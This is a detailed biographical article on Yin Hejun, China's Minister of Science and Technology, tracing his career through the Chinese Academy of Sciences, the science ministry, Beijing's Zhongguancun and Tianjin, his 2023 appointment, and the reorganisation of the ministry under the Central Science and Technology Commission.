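# Yin Hejun, China's Minister of Science and Technology: career and public record

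## Education and posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

Yin Hejun (阴和俊, born 14 January 1963) is a Chinese electronics engineer and politician who has headed China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) since October 2023. The ministry is responsible for science policy, national research programmes and international science cooperation. Yin comes from Gujiao, in the northern province of Shanxi, and joined the Chinese Communist Party in June 1983. He has spent most of his working life at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the national academy, which also runs many research institutes. He worked there from 1995 to 2015 and again from December 2020 to October 2023. Between those periods, he held posts in the science ministry, Beijing and Tianjin.

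### Party posts, state posts and rank

Chinese public institutions have two sets of posts. In a ministry, the minister and vice ministers hold state posts. The ministry also has a Party group (党组, "CPC Leading Group" in official English), the Communist Party body that leads it, headed by a Party Secretary. Mostly the same people hold both kinds of post. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Leadership* page lists Yin as minister and secretary of the Party group, and each of his four vice ministers as a member of the group. The group's nine members also include the ministry's discipline inspector, its secretary general, the president of the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* and the president of the National Natural Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research.

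The Party Secretary has more authority than the minister, according to the South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive*, and by convention one person usually holds both posts. At MOST, different people held them for years. Yin's predecessor, Wang Zhigang, was Party Secretary but only a vice minister from July 2012 to March 2018, according to *CV Wang ZHIGANG Minister of Science and Technology China* (2018), from Austria's science ministry (BMBWF). The minister was then Wan Gang, an automotive expert from the small China Zhi Gong Party and one of the few ministers outside the Communist Party. Wang was Wan's deputy in the government but headed the Party group that led the ministry.

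An official can hold ministerial rank, the grade of a minister or provincial leader, without being a minister. The academy's journal prints the grade in brackets after a job title. Its profile of the chemist Hou Jianguo, *新任命的中国科学院院长、党组书记侯建国简介* (2020), gives Hou vice-ministerial rank as president of the University of Science and Technology of China in 2008 and full ministerial rank as a CAS vice president from 2018. Yin took a CAS post at full ministerial rank in 2020 and kept the same rank when he became a minister three years later.

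The main source for the dates and titles of an official like Yin is the short CV that institutions and state media release on appointment. A typical one is the academy journal's profile of Liu Weiping, *新任命的中国科学院党组副书记、副院长（正部长级）刘伟平简介* (2016). Liu took the same kind of CAS post in 2016 that Yin took in 2020. The profile gives his birthplace and birth month, when he started work and joined the Party, his schooling, his posts and their years, and the Party congresses he attended. It includes his time as governor of Gansu province, but not what he did there or why he left. A scientist's profile also lists research fields and prizes, as Hou's does.

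Yin's record also gives exact months but little information about decisions. News items about his visits to research institutes fill part of the gap, but the host institutes wrote them, and an institute is unlikely to print anything unflattering about a visit by its own superior.

### The academy

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) was founded on 1 November 1949, a month after the People's Republic. In its 2014 reform plan, *中国科学院“率先行动”计划暨全面深化改革纲要*, CAS defined itself as China's highest academic institution in the natural sciences, the country's highest advisory body on science and technology, and a comprehensive centre for research in natural science and high technology.

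The academic role of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) rests on its members, scientists elected by existing members. Beijing Review (2009) reported 714 of them in six sections, from mathematics and physics to the technological sciences. Membership is an honour and carries no management authority. The research role is far larger in staff and money, and Yin made his career there. At the end of 2012, while he was a vice president, CAS had 124 institutions directly under it, including 104 research institutes, as well as 25 affiliated legal entities and stakes in 22 holding enterprises. A CAS vice president therefore helps manage an organisation that is closer to a national laboratory system than to a learned society.

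### Education and research field

Yin graduated in 1983 from the Taiyuan Institute of Technology, now Taiyuan University of Technology, in the capital of his home province. He received a master's degree in radiophysics, the physics of radio waves, from Xidian University in 1989. According to the South China Morning Post, he worked at the Taiyuan university for three years before starting a doctorate at the CAS Institute of Electronics.

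His doctorate was in electromagnetic fields and microwave technology. Microwaves are radio waves with wavelengths from about a millimetre to a metre. Specialists in the field calculate how these waves travel along a cable or a hollow metal guide, how an antenna sends them out, and how they scatter when they hit an aircraft or the ground. They use these calculations to design circuits and antennas. Radar and satellite communication both depend on this work. The discipline is one of two branches at Peking University's *Institute of Applied Electronics*, where research includes electronics for microwaves and for terahertz waves, the next band up in frequency.

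The Institute of Electronics, which Yin joined, had long specialised in imaging radar. An ordinary radar needs a very long antenna to make out fine detail from a distance. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) achieves this with a short antenna by moving it along a flight path and combining the echoes recorded at each point. It can produce images at night and through cloud. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Development of SAR imaging technology in China over the past 25 years* (2004), scientists at the institute obtained their first images from a prototype airborne system on 17 September 1979. Yin was director when the academy published that history, but the radar programme was already well over a decade old when he arrived as a student, so his directorship alone does not justify crediting him with its results.

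Yin's own research is hard to identify. Neither the South China Morning Post nor China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials, mentions a paper, patent or scientific prize of his, or says he was elected to the academy. The closest thing to an assessment of his technical contribution came in 2017, when state media quoted Cai Qi, then Party Secretary of Beijing and Yin's new superior, as crediting him with a significant role in filling gaps in Chinese science and technology and in military equipment. That would fit someone who had run a radar institute, but Cai was complimenting an incoming deputy, and he names no project in the quoted words.

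### When he took his doctorate

Sources give different dates for Yin's doctorate. According to accounts based on the CV released with his December 2020 appointment, he graduated in March 1995 and stayed on at the institute. The South China Morning Post gives the year as 2005.

Yin became director of the institute in August 2001, so if he finished his doctorate in 2005, he would have led the institute for four years without one. That looks odd but is possible, since officials sometimes take degrees while in post. The newspaper's own chronology is a bigger problem for the 2005 date. It says he earned his master's degree in 1989 and then spent three years at Taiyuan before starting his doctorate, which puts the start at about 1992. The doctorate would then have taken a normal three years if he finished in 1995, but thirteen if he finished in 2005.

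According to the same article, Yin spent almost a decade at the institute after graduation, rising from researcher to director, before he became a vice president of the academy in 2008. That decade would end close to 2006, when he left the directorship according to China Vitae, if he graduated in 1995, but would run well past 2008 if he graduated in 2005.

Another error in the article makes its dates easier to doubt. It gives 2011 as the year Yin joined the science ministry, but a few paragraphs earlier it gives 2015 as the year he arrived as vice minister. Wang Zhigang joined the ministry in March 2011, according to the CV that BMBWF published, so the writer or an editor seems to have attached Wang's date to Yin. The 1995 date is almost certainly right, and 2005 is probably an error of a decade.

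### Running the Institute of Electronics

Yin rose quickly after receiving his doctorate in 1995. In August 1999, at 36, he became executive deputy director of the institute, the senior deputy who handles daily business and often succeeds the director. He became director two years later.

The academy's Party group appoints the directors of its institutes. In April 2018, for example, Hou Jianguo, then a CAS vice president and deputy Party Secretary, led a delegation to another institute, the Institute of Chemistry in Beijing. Before nearly 200 staff, the head of the academy's personnel bureau read out the Party group's decision to name Zhang Deqing director and three others deputy directors (CAS Institute of Chemistry, *中国科学院党组副书记、副院长侯建国带队到化学所宣布新一届行政领导班子任职决定*, 2018). Details of the procedure may have differed in 2001.

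Institutes also have both an administrative and a Party leader, often two different people. The director is responsible for research plans, laboratories and the transfer of results to industry. The Party Secretary handles what officials call Party building, which includes political study, branch activities and the recruitment and discipline of members. The sources on Yin's time at the Institute of Electronics list him only as director.

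### The high-technology bureau and the first vice presidency

In 2006 Yin moved to CAS headquarters to head the High Technology Research and Development Bureau. Headquarters bureaus are the level between the academy's leaders and its institutes. They organise programmes involving several institutes and monitor their progress, so Yin went from managing one laboratory's work to supervising a whole field.

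That field appears to have included space, because Yin's successor at the bureau, Tian Jing, accompanied the academy's president to a sounding rocket site on Hainan island in February 2009. Sounding rockets carry instruments to high altitude for a few minutes without entering orbit. The National Space Science Center's *CAS President Lu Yongxiang Inspects CSSAR Hainan Rocket Sounding Department* (2009) records the visit. Yin had left the bureau a year earlier, so the visit does not show that he supervised this site or any particular space mission.

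Yin became a vice president of CAS in January 2008. Indirect evidence supports the month. The geologist Ding Zhongli became a vice president that same month, according to his CV on the CAS Institute of Geology and Geophysics website. The first 2008 issue of the academy's English-language bulletin also carried short items headed with the names of Yin, Ding and a third man, Zhan Wenlong, on adjoining pages, according to the contents list in Oriprobe's *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2008). Bulletins tend to group such items when several people take office at once. Like Yin, Ding had been executive deputy director and then director of a CAS institute, which suggests that the academy was following an established promotion path.

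The State Council, China's cabinet, appoints and removes CAS vice presidents. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023) reports one such round of changes. Each vice president oversees certain fields. The academy redrew these portfolios in May 2013, during Yin's term, when its president, Bai Chunli, launched a reform of headquarters. The CAS Institute of Chemistry's *中科院启动实施机关科研管理改革* (2013) describes a meeting where the academy announced new departments, their heads and the division of duties among its leaders. One group of departments would manage research and the other general administration.

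Six months later, on 7 November 2013, Yin visited the Institute of Chemistry to review its high-technology projects and its share of the academy's priority programme in nanotechnology, both part of his portfolio. A deputy head of the headquarters bureau for major programmes chaired the meeting. Zhang Deqing, who was already director, thanked Yin and the bureau for their long support, and five researchers reported on the aims and latest results of their parts of the programme.

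Yin's reply was mostly about management. He reminded the scientists that the programme had been hard to win, and asked its chief scientist and the institutes doing the work to supervise it more closely while it ran. He demanded clear goals, output that assessors could check, results that people could use, and applications that had some influence. Afterwards he toured a site for the commercial development of a printing process based on nanomaterials. This account, from the CAS Institute of Chemistry's *阴和俊副院长调研化学所* (2013), is the most specific evidence of what he asked of researchers in his first term.

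Yin also made trips less closely related to his background. On 23 and 24 November 2013 he inspected the Xishuangbanna Tropical Botanical Garden, a CAS institution in the far south-west. Ai (2013), in *CAS Vice President Yin Hejun inspects XTBG*, listed an environmentally friendly rubber plantation, laboratories, and plots of physic nut and Inca peanut among his stops. By then he had been a vice president for almost six years. The academy adopted a reform plan in the summer of 2014, after Xi Jinping had told it to lead the country in research, talent and policy advice. Yin remained a vice president until he left for the science ministry in November 2015.

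### Return with ministerial rank

Yin returned to CAS five years later in a more senior position. The academy's list of its leaders dates his second term as vice president from December 2020 to October 2023. Some accounts put the appointment in November 2020, perhaps counting from the decision. Yin succeeded Hou Jianguo as vice president and deputy Party Secretary when Hou became the academy's president and Party Secretary.

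The Party post matters because the sources attach ministerial rank to the two posts together. The 2016 profile of Liu Weiping does this, as do Hou's profile and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *WU Zhaohui*, a page on Yin's successor, the computer scientist Wu Zhaohui. The academy's list of leaders seems to follow the same hierarchy, since it places Yin and Wu ahead of Zhang Yaping, a vice president since 2020, although Wu arrived only in 2024.

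The post did not require a research career. Liu had studied aircraft design and worked in an aviation factory, but came to CAS after three decades in provincial government. Hou was a chemist who had also been a vice minister of science and a deputy Party Secretary in the Guangxi region. Yin's experience in laboratories, a ministry and two large cities was closer to Hou's.

On the afternoon of 26 December 2020, about three weeks into the job, Yin returned to the CAS Institute of Chemistry for a visit that involved both the state and Party sides of his post. According to the institute's *中国科学院副院长、党组副书记阴和俊莅临化学所调研* (2020), he saw the exhibition hall and a laboratory for molecular nanostructures. He then talked with researchers in a room that the laboratory's Party branch used for political education, and praised both the branch's work and the laboratory's scientific output.

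At the meeting that followed, Zhang Deqing, who was still director, reported on national research centres, results under the five-year plan that was about to end, and the transfer of inventions to industry. The institute's Party Secretary, Fan Qinghua, reported on Party building. One official from headquarters then approved of the institute's work in materials and energy. Another praised its training of scientists and passed on news of the science ministry's planning for the next five years. A third singled out its "political birthday cards", a Party-building activity.

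Yin, who spoke last, called the institute old, large and famous. He told it to serve national strategy, aim for world-class standards and become a source of original discoveries. He asked staff and students to study Xi's statements on science and the decisions of recent Party meetings, and to work for technological self-reliance. He also called for stronger Party leadership and for patriotism and dedication among scientists.

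Yin had talked in 2013 about supervising a programme and checking its output, but in 2020, at the same institute and before the same director, he talked mainly about political direction. His new Party post and the wider change in official language under Xi partly explain the difference. Some of it may also come from who wrote the reports. The institute's science and technology office wrote up the 2013 visit and its general office wrote up the one in 2020, and each probably noted what concerned it most.

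In April 2021, Yin visited the Institute of Applied Ecology in the north-east, where he inspected a laboratory for conservation farming, a bank of microbial strains and a herbarium. He again heard from the director on research and the Party Secretary on Party building. According to the institute's *YIN Hejun Coms to inspect IAE* (2021), he encouraged it to take on major national tasks and offer better conditions to attract and keep talented people. He said it should serve the need for shelter forests, food security and the protection of the region's black soil, and told it to organise the study of Party history carefully.

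Neither report describes him allocating money or choosing between projects. Such decisions are made at headquarters meetings, which institute news pages do not cover. Yin left for the science ministry in October 2023, and the academy's list shows no one in his post until Wu took over in March 2024.

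## Posts in the science ministry, Beijing and Tianjin, 2015 to 2020

Between his two periods at CAS, Yin became a vice minister of science and technology in November 2015, a vice mayor of Beijing in April 2017 and a deputy Party Secretary of Tianjin in October 2018. All three posts carry vice-ministerial rank, which he already had as a CAS vice president. He rose in rank only when he returned to the academy in December 2020.

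### Vice minister of science and technology

A Chinese ministry has several vice ministers, who each supervise some of its departments and represent it in those fields. Yin was responsible for high technology and international cooperation, according to the South China Morning Post. He worked under the minister, Wan Gang, and the Party Secretary, Wang Zhigang.

An attendance list supports the newspaper's account of his duties. On 9 January 2017, Yin met a group of Hong Kong scientists who had come to Beijing for the national science awards. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Vice Minister Yin Meets with the HK Delegation* (2017) lists nine officials who joined him. Only two were directors general, and they headed the departments for international cooperation and for high-tech development. The other seven were deputies.

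Most of Yin's known work as vice minister was diplomatic. Governments that sign a science agreement often set up a joint committee to review projects and agree on new ones. On 12 May 2016, Yin co-chaired a meeting of the China-Finland committee with Jari Gustafsson, the senior official in Finland's economy ministry. They discussed clean technology, communications, climate change, the bioeconomy, joint funding and exchanges of researchers. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *16th China-Finland S&T Joint Committee Meeting Held in Beijing* (2016) also mentions a working-level meeting afterwards to act on what the two sides had agreed.

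In August he co-chaired a similar committee with Hong Kong, which has its own research system. Part of its purpose is to bring Hong Kong scientists into mainland programmes. Since 2006, 475 of them had worked on 162 projects under national programmes, 28 as project leaders, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *The 11th Meeting of the Mainland-HK Committee of S&T Cooperation* (2016). Yin had been at the ministry for nine months, so nearly all of this work took place before he arrived. The Hong Kong Government's *S for IT and Vice Minister of Science and Technology co-chair 11th* confirms his role but quotes only his counterpart, Nicholas Yang.

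Science minister Wan Gang and John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, led the China-U.S. joint commission on science and technology cooperation when it met in Beijing on 3 November 2016. Yin attended as a member of the Chinese side, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *16th China-U.S. Joint Commission Meeting on S&T Cooperation Held in Beijing* (2016).

He also met ministers and officials from poorer neighbouring countries at regional forums on technology transfer. In June 2016 he met representatives of Afghanistan, the Maldives, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Pakistan in the south-western city of Kunming, and in September he met representatives of Malaysia, Laos and Myanmar in Nanning, near the Vietnamese border. The Ministry of Science and Technology's accounts, *Vice Minister Yin Meets Ministers of 5 South Asian Countries* (2016) and *Vice Minister Yin Hejun Meets With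 Senior Science and Technology Officials* (2016), include the guests' praise for Chinese programmes but none of Yin's remarks.

Two Ministry of Science and Technology accounts from November 2016 do include his remarks. In *Vice Minister Yin Hejun Meets with Turkish Deputy Minister* (2016), he proposes that China and Turkey explore a joint fund for research and cooperate in fields from agriculture to space. In *Vice Minister Yin Met Iranian Deputy Minister for Research & Technology* (2016), he makes the same funding proposal to Iran in nearly the same words. Both visitors also credit their own countries with achievements in electronic information, nanomaterials, biology and aerospace, in that order. Ministry staff probably worked from a template, so the texts are poor evidence of what anyone said, though they are good evidence that the meetings took place.

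Yin made a more definite commitment at the January 2017 meeting with the Hong Kong scientists, telling them that the ministry would introduce measures to support cooperation and speed up Hong Kong's integration into the national innovation system. He moved to Beijing's city leadership two months later, leaving the commitment largely for others to carry out.

There is much less evidence of his work on high technology. The main reform of those years was the National Key R&D Program, which the ministry launched in February 2016. It absorbed two older national programmes, 863 and 973, according to *Press Conference on the Launch and Implementation of the National Key R&D*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hou Jianguo, then also a vice minister, presented the programme to the press. Yin had arrived only three months earlier, too late to have designed it, but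 his departments probably managed parts of it later.

### Beijing and Zhongguancun

In March 2017 Yin joined the Standing Committee of Beijing's municipal Party committee, the small group that makes the city's main decisions. The following month he became a vice mayor, a post that involves carrying out policy in a few assigned fields. Most vice mayors do not sit on the Standing Committee, but Yin had a say in the city's policies as well as carrying some of them out.

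He was also Party Secretary of the Zhongguancun Administrative Committee, the city agency for Beijing's main technology district. Zhongguancun began as a neighbourhood of universities and CAS institutes in the north-west of the city. In October 1980 the physicist Chen Chunxian opened a technology service office in a small storehouse at the CAS Institute of Physics. The office was mainland China's first private technology company, according to People's Daily's *创新激荡中关村* (2018), and Chen hoped to build a Chinese Silicon Valley. Other researchers left their institutes to start firms nearby.

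The central government approved an experimental zone for new technology in 1988, the Zhongguancun Science Park in 1999 and a national innovation zone in 2009. The innovation zone now consists of 16 parks across Beijing. The government often tests new rules on firms there before extending them elsewhere. One early company, for example, registered with capital made up entirely of intangible assets. Allowing this helps founders who have an invention but little money.

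Baidu, Xiaomi, the ride-hailing company Didi and the AI chip designer Cambricon all developed in Zhongguancun. By 2018 it had more than 20,000 high-tech firms, over 320 of them publicly listed, and the city planned to favour AI and nine other industries there. AI companies could recruit from nearby universities and look for investors in the same district. According to China Daily's *Zhongguancun Science Park's focus on AI paying dividends* (2019), 1,832 venture capital institutions invested in the area in 2018.

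Beijing consistently has the most registered large AI models in China, according to a statement by its mayor, Yin Yong, reported in Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). Yin Yong was also a vice mayor in 2018, so English-language reports from that year that mention only "Vice Mayor Yin" could mean him or Yin Hejun. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2024 that Beijing's Zhongguancun district plays a crucial role in technological self-reliance, according to the State Council.

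The Administrative Committee supports these firms but does not run them. Its duties include planning the parks, setting standards for the projects they admit, assessing their performance and managing foreign contacts, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission and Zhongguancun Science Park Administrative Committee*. That page describes the committee today, when it works jointly with the city's science commission.

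The Zhongguancun Administrative Committee's annual report on open government, *中关村管委会2017年政府信息公开工作年度报告*, is a closer source for Yin's first year. In 2017 the committee promoted a package of support policies called "1+4" and explained it to nearly a thousand representatives of small firms. It held open pitching sessions to choose advanced projects for support, and published the names of the companies it planned to fund. It also set up an advice window on entry rules for foreign professionals. Ten liaison offices abroad, including ones in Silicon Valley, Sydney and Germany, publicised those rules at more than 80 events.

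The annual report does not mention Yin. The committee's director, Zhai Lixin, was "responsible for the overall work", according to the Beijing Institute of Technology's *Alumni Zhai Lixin Elected Deputy Secretary and Director of Zhongguancun Administrative Committee*. Zhai was also its deputy Party Secretary, so he ranked below Yin but seems to have run the committee day to day. Yin probably set its direction and represented it in the city's leadership.

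High-tech firms in the district had revenue of 5.3 trillion yuan in 2017 and 5.9 trillion (about $857 billion) in 2018, a rise of 11%. This growth is weak evidence of Yin's ability, because he was in Beijing for only about 18 months and the district had been growing for decades.

The best record of Yin's own work as vice mayor comes from a trip to Germany. On 11 April 2018, in Berlin, he and Hans Uszkoreit, a director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), unveiled the European branch of a Zhongguancun company, the Artificial Intelligent Technology Center (AITC). AITC was a Sino-German joint venture that represented DFKI in China and offered start-ups seed money, technology and mentors. The branch would work on language processing, knowledge-based AI, smart manufacturing and computer vision.

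AITC also signed an agreement for DFKI to share more AI technology with China for academic and commercial use, according to China Daily's *Zhongguancun, Germany reach deal over AI technology* (2018). The event was connected to Yin's Zhongguancun post and involved the two fields he had handled at the ministry. His presence gave it official backing, but it is not clear from the article whether he helped negotiate the deal.

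### Cai Qi's assessment

According to the South China Morning Post, Cai Qi credited Yin in 2017 with filling gaps in Chinese technology and military equipment, and described him as familiar with research and technology management, broad-minded, and strongly committed to reform and innovation.

Most of this praise is weak evidence. Cai was welcoming a new deputy and would have had little time to see him work. Almost any official with a technical background could receive the same compliments about reform and breadth of mind.

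The remark about military equipment is more specific, and Cai or his staff may have taken it from Yin's personnel file. Yin was therefore likely involved in some defence work, probably at the Institute of Electronics. But a "significant role" could mean solving a technical problem or managing the people who solved it. Secrecy around military research also makes the claim hard to check.

In October 2023, an atmospheric physicist at CAS told the same newspaper that Yin was an experienced administrator with the skills to promote cutting-edge technology. The physicist asked for anonymity and so had less reason than Cai to flatter Yin. The comment is also about Yin as a manager, and it includes no example of a decision he made.

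### Deputy Party Secretary of Tianjin

Tianjin is a large port city near Beijing with the administrative status of a province. Yin became a deputy Party Secretary of Tianjin and a member of its Party Standing Committee in October 2018. The mayor, Zhang Guoqing, was also a deputy Party Secretary, according to China Daily's *Zhang Guoqing* (2018), but he mainly ran the city government. Yin was the full-time deputy and held no government post. A full-time deputy in a Chinese province often handles Party organisation and helps the Party Secretary with general business.

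Yin's duties in Tianjin are unclear. China Vitae gives only his title. The South China Morning Post calls him a "senior government official" there, although his post was in the Party. None of the sources on his career describes a decision, speech or visit he made in these two years, so Tianjin is the least documented of the three posts.

The work of his predecessor, Huai Jinpeng, offers a possible clue. Huai, a computer scientist and former university president, held the post from December 2016 to September 2017 and promoted the World Intelligence Congress, a large AI event that Tianjin first held in 2017. In China Services Info's *Tianjin opens a new page of Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region strategy*, he presents the congress as part of the plan to develop Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding Hebei province together.

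There is no direct evidence that Yin took over this work, though he would have been an obvious person to do so. Xinhua reported that companies and the city signed 200 agreements at the congresses of 2017 to 2019, with planned investment of 261 billion yuan. Only the 2019 congress took place during Yin's time in Tianjin, and the amount actually invested may differ from the planned total.

### Provincial experience and Party standing

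Experience in a province or large city helps Chinese officials win promotion because it tests them on a wider range of problems. A research administrator deals mostly with scientists and projects, while a city leader also handles budgets, land, employers and public complaints. Local governments carry out much of national policy, so a minister who has worked in one should better understand what they can do. The CAS physicist said that Yin's time as Beijing's vice mayor would benefit China's science reforms.

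Several of Yin's colleagues followed similar routes. Huai had been a vice minister before he went to Tianjin, and became education minister in 2021. Zhang Guoqing came to local government from the state arms manufacturer NORINCO and later became a vice premier. Zhang opened the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, which Yin attended as science minister, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2025).

These examples include only people who rose, so they cannot show how much the local posts helped. A local post was also not essential for becoming science minister. Yin's predecessor, Wang Zhigang, had made his career in state-owned companies, including China Electronics Technology Group, before joining the ministry.

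Yin also rose in the Party. In October 2017, while he was in Beijing, the Party's 19th congress elected him an alternate member of the Central Committee. The committee has about 200 full members, who vote, and about 170 alternates, who attend without a vote. Zhang and Huai became full members at the same congress, ranking above Yin.

Yin became a full member of the Central Committee at the 20th congress in October 2022. By then he was back at CAS and had held ministerial rank for almost two years. Full membership is usual for ministers and provincial leaders, and he had it a year before he took charge of the science ministry.

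## Appointment as Party Secretary and minister in October 2023

In early October 2023, Yin replaced Wang Zhigang as Party Secretary of the science ministry. On 24 October the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which acts for China's legislature between its yearly sessions, removed Wang as minister and appointed Yin. Zhengzhou Daily (2023) printed the presidential order that Xi Jinping signed that day to put the decision into effect. *Top legislature approves laws, decision* (2023), a China Daily article on the legislature's English website, also reports the change.

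Wang remained minister when the government announced a reorganisation of the ministry in March 2023, so Yin's appointment does not date from that month. The full NPC endorsed Wang as part of the new cabinet on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *China's national legislature endorses secretary-general of State Council, ministers* (2023).

That summer, headlines in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Photo News* still used the title "Minister" for Wang Zhigang when he met the Cuban ambassador (30 June) and the head of the International Energy Agency (7 August), and when he spoke at a technology forum with south-east Asian countries (23 August). Yin first appears there on 23 October, when he met the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. The headline used the title "Party Secretary" because he did not become minister as well until the next day.

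### Why the two appointments came apart

The central Party leadership chooses a ministry's Party Secretary and can do so at any time. To appoint a minister, the premier nominates a candidate, the legislature votes to endorse the nominee and the president signs an order, as the State Council described when the new cabinet took office in March 2023. The State Council appoints vice ministers itself, without a legislative vote. In September 2023 it named Chen Jiachang a vice minister of science, Xinhua reported.

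The NPC Standing Committee usually meets about every two months. On 13 October, its leaders called a session for 20 to 24 October, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2023). Yin therefore had to wait for that session, and the committee voted on his appointment at the closing meeting, with 162 members present. He then took an oath to the constitution in the Great Hall of the People, according to the National People's Congress' *Senior officials pledge allegiance to Constitution* (2023).

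For about two weeks, Wang was the minister but Yin had more authority in the ministry. This broke the convention that one person holds both posts, but it was a fairly common way to change ministers. Lan Fo'an became Party chief of the finance ministry in late September and finance minister on the day Yin became science minister. Lan's appointment as minister was "widely expected" after he became Party chief, according to Caixin's *China Names Lan Foan to Be New Finance Minister* (2023).

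The decision of 24 October also removed Li Shangfu as defence minister and Qin Gang from his remaining cabinet post. Both were reportedly under investigation. The presidential order gives no reason for any of the removals, but Wang's case looks different. Li had been out of public view for months, while Wang had been receiving foreign guests until at least August. Ministers normally retire at around 65, and Wang was about 66, as was the outgoing finance minister, Liu Kun.

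### Wang Zhigang

Wang came from the state electronics industry. He worked on a rural commune in Anhui province from 1976 to 1978, then studied informatics at the institute that is now Xidian University, where Yin later earned his master's degree. He spent 14 years at a research institute of the electronics ministry and then ran a state software company. In 2002 he joined the leadership of the new China Electronics Technology Group, a state company with a large military business, and was its general manager from 2003 to 2011.

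The BMBWF's CV of Wang dates his move to the science ministry to March 2011. The South China Morning Post mistakenly gave that year for Yin. Wang was already Party Secretary when he became minister in March 2018, and he held both posts for more than five years.

In those years American restrictions on technology exports changed how Wang talked about his job. In 2019 he listed long-term planning, core technologies and a high-quality innovation system as the ministry's priorities. By December 2022 he was writing about "resolutely winning the battle for critical technologies". Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* compares the two statements and notes that Xi's language had changed in the same way.

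### The ministry Yin took over

The State Council published its reorganisation plan on 7 March 2023, and the NPC approved it on 10 March. It was the ninth such round since 1982, according to NPC Observer (2023). Richard Suttmeier, a retired University of Oregon political scientist, said it was the most radical change in Chinese innovation policy since Mao's time, Technology Times (2023) reported.

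Under the State Council's reform plan, the ministry kept basic research, national laboratories, major national projects, the transfer of research results to industry, research integrity, science prizes and international cooperation. It gave up several other areas of work:

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| Science policy for farming and rural areas | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Science policy for social development, including health and the environment | National Development and Reform Commission, environment ministry, National Health Commission and others |
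| High-technology industry policy, science parks and technology markets | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |

The industry ministry gained much of the high-technology work that Yin had supervised as a vice minister. It was also to guide national innovation zones such as Zhongguancun.

The loss of the high-technology zones was probably the ministry's most serious, according to Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. In 2020 the 169 zones produced 13.3% of China's GDP, and the firms in them accounted for 49% of all corporate research spending. The ministry did not own the zones, but it guided them, and local managers had good reason to please it. By some accounts the two ministries were still arguing over control in mid-2023.

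Yin arrived at the ministry before the transfers were complete. According to Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023), the authorities did not release details of the changes at five other government bodies until around 13 October, between his two appointments.

The ministry also lost four agencies that manage research projects. Their science budgets for 2022 totalled about 24 billion yuan, according to figures from Naughton and colleagues. The two largest agencies, with almost four-fifths of that money, went to the National Natural Science Foundation. The ministry still manages the foundation, so it kept indirect oversight of most of the money, though its own departments no longer ran the agencies.

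Chinese critics had wanted this separation for years. The ministry managed more than 40 billion yuan of research funding in 2020, the most of any central department. Li Zhimin, a former head of the education ministry's science centre, objected that the same body made the plans, handed out the money and judged the results. Caixin's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) quotes him and other specialists who favoured the change. The biologist Rao Yi and two colleagues had proposed a very similar change in *Nature* in 2004.

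A reorganisation in 2018 had the same aim, but the ministry kept direct control of the four agencies. Naughton and colleagues therefore read the 2023 transfer as a tacit admission that the earlier reform had failed. They doubt that the new arrangement will solve the problem everywhere. Officials in the agriculture and health ministries know their fields better than science ministry staff do, but they have stronger reasons to interfere in the choice of projects.

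### The Central Science and Technology Commission

The reorganisation also put a new Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, above the ministry. The commission deliberates on national science strategy, decides on major research projects, plans the national laboratory system and coordinates military and civilian research. It replaced four older coordinating groups, and the national committee on science and technology ethics now works under it. The Party's full plan, translated by CSET as *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, makes the science ministry the commission's executive body.

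The older groups mostly coordinated departments. The commission can also make policy and issue documents in its own name, so it has more power over ministries that disagree with each other.

The public did not know who led the Central Science and Technology Commission for more than a year. In June 2024, Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* named the director as Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice premier and a former materials researcher. Naughton and colleagues had thought Xi himself would probably be the chair, and the Asia Society had presumed the same. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more.

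Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, reports that the commission's office sits inside the science ministry and that outside analysts believe the minister directs it. The office handles daily business, approves new state-backed laboratories and reviews the national research programme with the finance ministry. Other ministries report to it twice a year on their research projects. If the analysts are right, Yin has a third post, which may give him more influence over other ministries than being minister does.

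### The official case and the doubts

Xiao Jie, the outgoing state councillor who presented the plan, justified the changes by citing a "severe situation" of international competition, containment and suppression in technology. The restructured ministry was meant to speed up self-reliance by directing resources to technologies that China could not yet make for itself. In a 2024 article in People's Daily, Yin described the result as a systematic rebuilding of how China leads and manages science, with the commission in charge of overall design and coordination.

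Analysts disagree about whether the ministry became weaker. CSET's introduction to the plan calls it weakened, and the South China Morning Post described it as relegated to administrative work for the commission. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) argues the opposite, on the grounds that the entire ministry serves as the commission's executive office, so other departments will treat its documents as orders from the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. Two ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had already adopted new guidelines on research projects that stress the commission's oversight.

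Those guidelines are good evidence that the ministry gained authority, since other departments changed their rules, but they do not show that research improved. The ministry's new authority depends on the commission, and therefore on Ding's support. In exchange, the ministry lost money and staff of its own, so Yin would have less to offer a reluctant department if that support faded.

The division of work may also cause trouble, because the ministry is supposed to oversee innovation from the laboratory to the finished product, but the industry ministry now guides the zones and technology markets where much of the later work happens. The Asia Society adds that focusing on a few contested technologies, such as semiconductors, could harm the wider research system.

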